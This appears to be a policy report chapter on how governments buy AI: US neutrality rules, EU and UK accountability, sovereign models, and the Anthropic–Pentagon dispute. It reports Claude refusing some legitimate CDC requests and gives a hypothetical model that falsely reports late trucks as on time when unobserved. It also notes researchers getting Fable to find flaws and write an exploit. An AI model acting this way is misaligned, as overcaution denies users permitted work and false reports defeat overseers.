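In December 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which explains how to apply the order. Under the memo, every vendor of a language model must provide its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, such as bias test results or the standing instructions that tell the model how to respond. OMB advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Contracts should let the agency terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

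Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the new requirements. The memorandum does not bind national security systems, but OMB encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use, found it hard to turn the principles into a standard clause. Its draft of March 2026 barred models from favouring "ideological dogmas" and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. The draft also gave the government the right to use a model for any lawful government purpose, a term that has caused larger disputes in defence contracts. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes how GSA removed the example in June and narrowed its licence to cover only the work in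 each contract, but still required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that objected to the revised draft.

GSA dropped most of the neutrality wording before issuing the clause. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to have its model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. GSA can still test the model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. If GSA ends a contract over a violation, the contractor pays at most 25% of the order's value towards removing the system, or $500,000 on a $2 million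 order.

GSA could have kept the stricter wording and accepted that fewer companies would sell to it. Its decision not to do so suggests that its demand for neutrality has limits, although it may also have concluded that no vendor could comply. The order and M-26-04 still apply to agencies, regardless of what the clause omits.

### One question, three requirements

Neutrality here means not favouring a side in a political dispute. Fairness means serving people in similar circumstances equally well, whatever group they belong to. Accountability means that an identifiable official answers for what a system does, and that people affected by a decision can learn the reasons for it and challenge it.

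Suppose a federal agency runs a chatbot for a benefit that requires recipients to work 80 hours a month. A woman with a back injury has just lost the benefit. Her injury exempts her from the work rule, but she does not know this. She asks the chatbot, "Why is the government punishing sick people with these work rules?"

| Reply | Neutral? | Fair? | Accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to discuss politics | Yes | No | No |
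| Sets out the arguments for and against work rules | Yes | No | No |
| Agrees that the rule is cruel, then explains the exemption and how to appeal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the rule, the exemption and how to appeal, without judging the rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the chatbot declined to answer her, it would easily pass a test of neutrality, because it would also turn away a man who asked why the government pays people not to work. But it would be treating her unfairly, since a claimant who calmly asked "Who is exempt?" would have got a useful answer. She would also be left without the information she needs to challenge the decision.

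The last reply meets all three requirements only because her question has a practical answer that avoids the dispute. If she asks whether work rules get people into jobs, truth-seeking and neutrality can conflict. Suppose good studies find that this rule had little effect on employment. Supporters of the rule may consider a chatbot partisan for accurately reporting that finding, but giving both sides equal weight would look neutral and mislead her about the evidence.

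Fairness can also conflict with the order's idea of neutrality. Suppose tests show that the chatbot fails to mention the exemption in 2% of English conversations and 8% of Spanish ones. The obvious remedy is to train it on more Spanish conversations. A cautious vendor might worry that this would appear to violate an order that treats "equity" as a bias, even though most people would see it as fixing a fault.

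### How a vendor can demonstrate neutrality

OMB gives prompt pairs as an example of a bias test. The tester makes the same request from opposite political sides, such as an essay in favour of work rules and an essay against them, and a grader compares the responses. A model fails if it writes a persuasive essay for one side and a list of caveats for the other.

Anthropic ran such a test on 1,350 pairs, using a Claude model as the grader, and published the results in November 2025. The share of pairs that models treated even-handedly ranged from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of Anthropic's own models scored 94% and 95%.

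In 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instead had more than 10,000 Americans judge models' answers to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats thought most of the models leaned left. The perceived slant shrank when the researchers told the models to be neutral. The two results are compatible, because a model can help both sides equally well when asked for an essay and still lean one way when asked for its own answer. Developers have since replaced these models, so an agency buying now would need new results.

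A good score on a neutrality test can mislead. A model can score well by refusing every political request, because it then treats both sides equally. Averages can also hide slant. A model that leans four points left on five topics and four points right on five others has an average slant of zero, although every answer is slanted. The test's format can change the result. Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that models forced to pick an answer from a questionnaire often expressed different views from those they gave in free text. Developers usually test the model alone, while the agency's users talk to a product with the agency's own instructions and documents added.

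The order prohibits *intentional* partisan judgements. Tests can detect slant, but they can't show whether anyone intended it, because a model can pick it up from its training text. The standing instructions are better evidence of intent because a reader can spot a partisan command in them, but they don't show slant that comes from training.

The demonstration would be more convincing if an outside tester wrote the prompt pairs, kept them secret and ran them on the finished chatbot. Agencies could do this under M-25-22, which already requires hidden test data for independent evaluations. They could also add ordinary questions from claimants and check whether the chatbot mentions exemptions and appeals, so that a refusal no longer counts as a success.

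### Should governments require neutrality?

Supporters have a good reason to treat government purchases differently from private ones. People of every party pay for a public chatbot and many have no alternative, so a slant that would be acceptable in a private product is harder to justify. Even a slight slant could matter over millions of conversations. Supporters also point to Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 produced images that changed the race of historical figures. Google had been trying to make its images more diverse, so the episode shows that trying to correct one bias can introduce new errors.

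Critics mostly accept that agencies should test for bias, but they object that vague wording gives officials too much power. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says she does not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means and fears that officials could label content ideological as a pretext for rejecting a vendor. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, believes GSA's changes reflect how technically and contractually unworkable the neutrality requirement is. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause still leaves some room for political pressure, though much less than the drafts did.

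Critics are right that a vendor whose model an agency can suspend at any time has reason to guess what the current administration wants to hear, which may change after an election. Having vendors publish their standing instructions and test results carries less of this risk, because citizens can judge the slant for themselves and no official has to define ideology. Requirements for factual accuracy are also easier to defend, at least for questions with a known answer.

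### European and British buyers

The European Union's model contract clauses for public buyers focus on accountability. An expert community supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025, with a full version for AI that EU law classes as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses are voluntary, and buyers can attach them to an ordinary contract. The full version covers risk management, the quality of training data, logs, human oversight and accuracy. It also covers the supplier's duty to help the buyer explain to people how the system reached a decision about them.

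British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their decisions affect equality, and they can't pass that duty on to a supplier. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached it because the force never checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential. The ruling gives British public bodies a reason to insist on evidence about bias before they sign a contract.

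The UK government also requires central departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that affect the public, including what each tool does and who is responsible for it. Compliance was slow, according to a parliamentary committee, and only 33 records had been published by January 2025. Neither these records nor the EU clauses include a test of political neutrality. Where they cover bias, they mainly cover discrimination.

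### Do agencies follow their own rules?

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, identified 94 AI-related requirements that American agencies must follow.

After the deadline for high-impact AI passed in April 2026, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. Some had, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Others were still working on it, and a few seem to have missed the deadline entirely. Some agencies had reclassified uses of AI. An agency may do this to correct a mistake or to avoid the work of complying, and outsiders will struggle to tell which.

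Agencies also seem to learn little from what they buy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) shows that their reported use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, and that in some cases vendors introduced AI an agency had not asked for. Yet agencies do not systematically collect lessons from these purchases, according to Lyskawa's *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements* (2026). If one agency finds that a chatbot misses exemptions, another may buy the same product without knowing about the problem.

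Even agencies that fully comply with OMB's guidance may be left with gaps, because GAO found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the guidance does not fully address the major privacy risks of AI. GAO recommended that OMB give agencies more direction, and OMB did not comment on the draft. These reviews concern procedures, so they can't show whether the chatbots agencies bought give citizens correct or neutral answers.

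### People who did not choose the system

In the formula for what buyers will pay, a benefits agency's share of the harm may be *negative*. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells 1,000 people that they do not qualify for a benefit worth $300 a month. They lose $3.6 million a year, which the government saves. If 100 of them appeal and win, the government pays them $360,000 and spends perhaps $200,000 handling the appeals, but it still saves about $3 million. Officials may care a great deal about claimants, and an agency can't always keep what it saves, but it has little financial reason to pay for a more accurate chatbot.

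The minimum practices in M-25-21 are meant to protect these people, but they may not cover the chatbot. If it only answers questions and a clerk decides each claim, the agency can argue that the chatbot's output is not a principal basis for any decision. Someone who never applies because of the chatbot's answer has no decision to appeal.

GSA's clause has a similar gap. It generally does not apply to AI that contractors use only on their own systems, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If a company handles appeals for an agency and its staff use a language model on the company's own systems to summarize them, a claimant could lose her benefit because of a bad summary, and the clause may not cover the model.

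The federal rules also apply only to the federal government. Under M-25-21, a score used to help decide whether an accused person stays in jail before trial is presumed to be high-impact. But most American defendants appear in state and local courts, and a county that buys such a score does not have to follow the memorandum.

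## Sovereignty and national purchases of AI

A government can lose access to an AI system if another government orders the vendor to stop supplying it, whatever safeguards the contract contains. On 12 June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most advanced models, and customers everywhere lost them for up to 19 days. Several governments were already paying for sovereign AI, which is AI that a state can run and govern without depending on a foreign company or government.

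### What a state can control

Suppose a European tax office uses an American company's model in a data centre in the European country's capital. Taxpayers' data stay in the country, so local courts and privacy regulators can protect the data more easily. But the American company runs the servers, so its engineers may be able to read the data. It also owns the weights, so the tax office can't move the model elsewhere. Because American law applies to the company, a US court may order it to hand over data stored abroad. The model may handle local tax terms badly, or answer questions about a disputed border the way its developer chooses. The company or the US government can also switch the model off.

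The analyst firm HFS Research calls this kind of arrangement "fantasy sovereign AI" because it satisfies the purchasing rules but removes almost none of the threat. The table compares it with two real systems.

| | Apertus in the Swiss canton of Ticino | French trial of Mistral's models | American model in a European data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where data sit | With the canton | Dedicated servers in France | Europe |
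| Who runs the servers | The canton's computer centre | Outscale, a French company | An American company |
| Who owns the weights | Anyone may keep and alter a copy | Mistral | The American developer |
| Whose law applies | Swiss | French and EU | American and local |
| Who chose the languages and values | Swiss public researchers | Mistral | The American developer |
| Who can switch it off | The canton | Mistral, Outscale or the French state | The developer or the US government |

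Ticino has the most control, but it still depends on foreign hardware, because Switzerland trained Apertus on American-designed chips. A buyer can also depend on a foreign supplier without knowing it, like the Cursor customers who were using a Chinese model. France's minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, told an inquiry of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that sovereignty first requires knowing one's dependencies.

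### What governments have bought

Apertus is a public project of two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Its weights and code are public, and outsiders can see which data went into it. EPFL's *Apertus* puts CSCS's contribution to the model and related research at more than 10 million processor-hours. That would be worth about $30 million at a hypothetical $3 an hour.

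The Swiss canton of Ticino has installed Apertus on its own systems to translate confidential documents, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. It gets privacy, a model that nobody can withdraw, and good coverage of Switzerland's languages. About 40% of the training data is not in English. The project also included some work on the model's behaviour. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes a charter of Swiss values that the researchers used to train the model's answers to controversial questions.

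None of this guarantees correct answers. The journalist Sara Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the digital agency Liip tried Apertus in a tool that answers Zurich residents' questions. The July version was better at declining to answer when it lacked information, but it still didn't keep to its sources as well as commercial models did. Liip has not used it for clients.

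France has instead bought from a private company, Mistral. In November 2025, the economics ministry and DINUM, the state's digital directorate, signed an agreement to test its models. The Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) caps the ministry's contribution at €129,849. It specifies servers with SecNumCloud status, a French security standard that also aims to keep data out of reach of non-European law. It does not mention any test of accuracy, bias or refusals, though a separate project agreement sets out the "essential requirements", which may include such tests.

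About 10,000 officials tried the resulting chatbot, called the Assistant. *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), an evaluation by DITP, the government's reform directorate, aimed to measure how they perceived and used it and how it affected them. DINUM's *L'Assistant* reports just over half a million messages in six months, or about two per user per week, and presents data protection as the reason to trust the tool.

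The government now plans to offer the Assistant to a million civil servants. Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026) puts the cost at around €700,000, or 70 cents each, and says the tool uses Mistral's models, but The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* says the government did not specify a supplier. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy objected that the government had not said where it would host the Assistant and that Mistral's main investors are not European. Mistral's independence became more complicated in July, when Microsoft decided to put billions of dollars into its European computing capacity, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI*.

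South Korea is stricter about where a model comes from. Its national programme gives competing companies processors and data to build Korean foundation models, and drops the weaker teams at each stage. In January 2026, it dropped the internet company Naver because part of Naver's model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Excluding foreign weights protects independence but does little to ensure good behaviour, since a model can give equally bad advice whether its parts are Korean or Chinese.

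India's budget shows most clearly how a state ranks these goals. In 2024, the government approved about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) for its AI Mission. The largest share, 44%, was for computing capacity. "Safe and trusted AI" got 20.46 crore, or 0.2%.

### How the June withdrawal happened

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anyone could use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to selected organisations, which could use it to defend their software.

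Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

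Anthropic couldn't reliably check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately and without public consultation. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Lawfare. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the Anthropic letter the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

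The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from all countries. It also questions whether answering a user's prompt counts as an export, because the user never sees the weights or code. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

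Anthropic also disputed the danger. It says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but others can check it by running the same prompts on those models.

On 26 June, the government let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that foreigners would have to wait for OpenAI's new model too. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for partners abroad.

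In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the US government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more coding requests that are harmless, so an American decision made the product slightly less useful for customers around the world.

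Good testing would not have protected a foreign buyer from losing access. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but British users still lost access to Fable. The European Union negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

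A contract clause that lets a buyer return to an earlier version would have helped more, because Opus 4.8 still worked. But Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may need to review their validation before switching. A bank that had tested only Fable for reading payslips would have had to test Opus too, or go back to using clerks.

### Did governments change what they buy?

*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects reactions from politicians in several countries. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Four days after the shutdown, the current prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced €655 million of extra public investment in AI, citing the risk of partners cutting off access. He also said that France's domestic intelligence agency would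 leave Palantir, an American data analytics company.

Between 2023 and 2025, DINUM, government departments and the state employment agency together committed only €53.6 million to AI, according to figures in IGAS, IGF and IGA's *AI and the public administration* (2026), a report by three state inspectorates. The €655 million is much larger, but the two sums aren't directly comparable because it also covers research, computing capacity and support for companies. Officials probably didn't plan it all in four days, because the November agreement already stated that the Mistral trial would guide purchases from mid-2026, which is when the government announced the wider rollout.

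Other purchases also predate the cut-off. France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral in January (The Star, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, 2026). Three days before the American order, Québec agreed to explore using AI from the Canadian developer Cohere in its public service (McLauchlan, *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government*, 2026). The European Commission had published its plan for technological sovereignty on 3 June. Nolan reports that under the proposal, only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, and all suppliers could compete for the rest.

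Cohere reported a "huge" number of enquiries after the withdrawal of Fable 5 (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*). But Cohere markets itself as an alternative to American suppliers, and an enquiry does not commit the buyer to a purchase. Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions from the American order (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*). They wanted Fable back, which suggests that they did not consider the available substitutes good enough.

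The withdrawal probably strengthened the case for existing plans and may have increased their budgets. There is no clear example yet of a government that bought a different model because of the withdrawal. Large public purchases often take more than a year, so contracts signed in 2027 will be better evidence.

### What companies say about country of origin

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of more than 3,000 business leaders published months before the withdrawal, found that 77% of companies consider an AI product's country of origin when they choose a vendor. This is weak evidence of demand, because a manager could truthfully answer yes whether they would pay double for a local model or use origin only to choose between two equally good products.

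Many companies, however, seem to stop caring about a model's origin when the alternatives are more expensive or less capable. Few of the British firms that DSIT surveyed named dependence on a single vendor as a barrier. Airbnb and DoorDash used Chinese models even though they must have known that Congress disliked it. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that European businesses are resisting digital independence because they expect it to reduce their efficiency.

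### Is sovereignty a safety property?

Demand for sovereignty over AI fits the definition of demand for AI safety, because control over a system can lower the chance or size of some harms. If a hospital relies on a model to sort urgent referrals and loses access to it overnight, patients may wait longer. A foreign government could also threaten to cut off access to win a trade dispute, and the threat might work even if it were never carried out.

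Foreign influence over a model's answers is another risk. In 2025 tests, the US government's CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. CAISI is not a neutral judge of Chinese models, but a ministry has good reason to worry about using a foreign model to draft its briefings.

How much a state should pay for protection against losing access to a foreign model depends on how long it expects a cut-off to last. Suppose an agency gets €10 million of value a year from such a model, with a 10% chance each year of a 19-day cut-off. Without a substitute, a cut-off would cost it about €520,000, or €52,000 a year on average. Switching to a domestic model that is 5% less useful would cost €500,000 a year, so on these invented figures it pays only if the typical cut-off lasts more than six months. A tested backup that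 preserves 80% of the value during a cut-off would save about €42,000 a year on average, so it might be worth buying if it is cheap to maintain.

The calculation leaves out political pressure and harm to patients, which could easily change the result. Still, it supports the view of Marc Warner, founder of the British AI company Faculty, who told Fortune (2026) that sovereignty is a continuum and that Europe should secure the most important points of control. An agency that worries only about being cut off could also keep a copy of a Chinese open-weight model for free. Governments that pay for a domestic model must therefore want something else as well, such as privacy, influence over the model's values or a national industry.

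Critics object that national programmes duplicate effort. If ten countries each spent 10 million processor-hours on similar models, nine of those training runs would add little. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should consider smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries. Open models also reduce duplication. AI Singapore saved some of the work by adapting Apertus, a Swiss model, for Southeast Asian languages.

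Sovereignty may also lower safety standards. A national developer trying to catch up has fewer staff and less computing power to spare for safeguards. An engineer at a company that uses Apertus estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch, so its developers are under pressure to improve its abilities first. After the withdrawal, the former British security minister Tom Tugendhat criticised his country for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. There is little evidence yet that sovereign programmes have cut safety work, and a weaker model is also less dangerous in some ways. The pressure to put abilities first should grow if these programmes get close to the frontier.

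The most basic objection is that controlling a model is different from controlling its behaviour. A model that belongs to the state, runs in the state's own data centre and works in its language can still invent a legal rule or mislead an official about what it has done. Domestic control can even endanger citizens, because a government that owns the chatbot on its benefits website can train it to favour the ruling party without needing a foreign company's agreement.

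### States that pay for testing and alignment

Britain's AI Security Institute employs researchers who test developers' models, such as Kimi K3. In July 2025, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It pays for research on keeping AI systems under human control, which ministries don't need for tasks such as translating documents or answering letters. Anyone can use the published results, including countries that contributed nothing, so a state concerned only with its own systems has reason to let others fund the work.

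Countries also need some sovereignty over their capacity to evaluate AI. Chatham House notes that American restrictions on foreign access also shut out AI safety institutes in other countries. A tester in London can examine an open-weight model at any time, but in effect needs American permission to examine the most capable closed models. The Center for American Progress argues that the US government's voluntary framework for new models has become a licensing system in practice, so foreign institutes may face the same problem with later releases.

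## Mission assurance and military buyers

Armed forces want mission assurance, which is confidence that a system will be available and perform as commanded during an operation. A bank can go back to using clerks for a day when its model fails, but a unit under fire may have no fallback. President Trump signed a memorandum meant to ensure that no company could cut American forces off from its AI, a week before the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5.

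### Six words for a dependable model

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) requires national security agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines these four terms but does not mention obedience or alignment. The table adds those two and applies all six to a hypothetical model that plans routes for an army's supply trucks.

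| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | On an ordinary day, it forgets one delivery in 50 |
| Robustness | Keeps performing in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | It plans badly once the enemy jams satellite navigation |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | After training to put safety before speed, it still picks the fastest road |
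| Controllability | People can monitor what it does and correct it | Dispatchers can't see or cancel a route it has sent to drivers |
| Obedience | Does what the person in charge orders | It refuses to plan a route it considers too dangerous |
| Alignment | Pursues the goals its developers and users intend, including when unobserved | It reports late trucks as on time when it expects no check |

A model can have some of these properties without the others. If a colonel orders the planner to use less fuel, an obedient but poorly aligned model might leave half the trucks at the depot. A controllable model might also be misaligned, but dispatchers would have a chance to notice and stop it.

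NSPM-11's definition of steerability doesn't specify who chooses the objectives. The developer shapes a model's behaviour in training, and the military later gives it instructions. Much of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what should happen when the developer and the military disagree.

### What the Pentagon asks for

In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, ordered officials to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. Meeting this deadline is to be a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It does not define alignment, which could mean agreement among offices or the behaviour of models, but in either case the department is choosing speed over caution.

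The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid deployment. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Thirty days is too short for some tests. Suppose the army wants to be 95% confident that its route planner makes a dangerous error in fewer than one in 10,000 plans. It would need about 30,000 trials without such an error. If each trial takes a team ten minutes to run and check, ten teams working eight hours a day would need about two months, and by then the developer might have released another model. Automated simulations would be much faster, but they can miss problems that soldiers would notice.

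The strategy also gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the vendor's usage policy forbids. A good argument for it is that voters can remove a government but not a company's management, and that a commander shouldn't have to study several vendors' policies during an attack. But the law may permit something harmful because legislators never imagined that a machine could do it.

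NSPM-11 extended the demand for independence from vendors. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade a system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. Procurement rules are supposed to make models from several vendors available, so that losing one vendor matters less.

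The memorandum is stricter about testing than the January strategy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes its requirement for rigorous testing as a departure from earlier guidance. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties. NSPM-11 does prohibit unlawful surveillance and hold commanders responsible for compliance, but it gives citizens no right to enforce these provisions in court.

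### Tests for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not necessarily have to approve each shot.

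Developers have to test these weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. They must show that the weapons work as expected and will stop or request human input if they can't carry out the commander's intentions. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and required a further review every year.

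The directive has a limit similar to that of medical device rules, which apply only to products intended for medical use. It covers a missile that picks its own target, but a language model that suggests targets to an officer generally doesn't count as a weapon. An officer who approves 80 suggestions in an hour still makes every decision, but has an average of only 45 seconds for each.

### Anthropic's two limits

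US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

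The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records, shopping histories and public posts, then use a model to combine them into a file on every person in a city.

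Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides therefore seemed to agree on what the military should do with Claude for now, but they disagreed about who should decide.

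The Pentagon feared that a company could interfere with its operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use.

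On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage and spying. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which implied that Claude was essential to the military even though the other threat treated it as a danger.

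Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

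The Pentagon valued freedom from vendors' limits so highly that it was prepared to lose a model it admired and pay to move its systems to others. But the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. By April, it was discussing how agencies might use the company's new Mythos model, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The table compares the results.

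| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Warning to Anthropic | Should have come first | Could come afterwards |
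| Result | Against the designation | For the designation, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, but she objected to the government also punishing Anthropic. She pointed out that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war.

The evidence contradicted that warning. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot open, change or switch off the military's copy, or see what the military asks it. The two limits existed only in the contract, so Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon and cloud companies also test each new Claude model before approving it, and the government never explained why those tests would miss a hidden fault. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black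 box" model.

That left distrust of Anthropic as the government's only reason to single the company out, and Michael's memo had based that distrust partly on the company's statements to the press. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech.

### How safety training became a supply chain risk

The appeals court reached the opposite result under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas began by describing how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons. He wrote that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

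In the best-documented case, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and there is no sign in the record that the CDC was unhappy with the result. Still, the case supports the Pentagon's broader worry, because it shows that a safeguard meant for the public can get in the way of legitimate government work.

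The 2018 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that any person may sabotage a product, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, to deny its use, among other effects. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the court took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Training a model to refuse a task fits both meanings. The court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that they did not matter.

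Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use systems that stay "trapped in amber". On this view, a vendor has influence through the next model, and the buyer can avoid that influence only by no longer updating.

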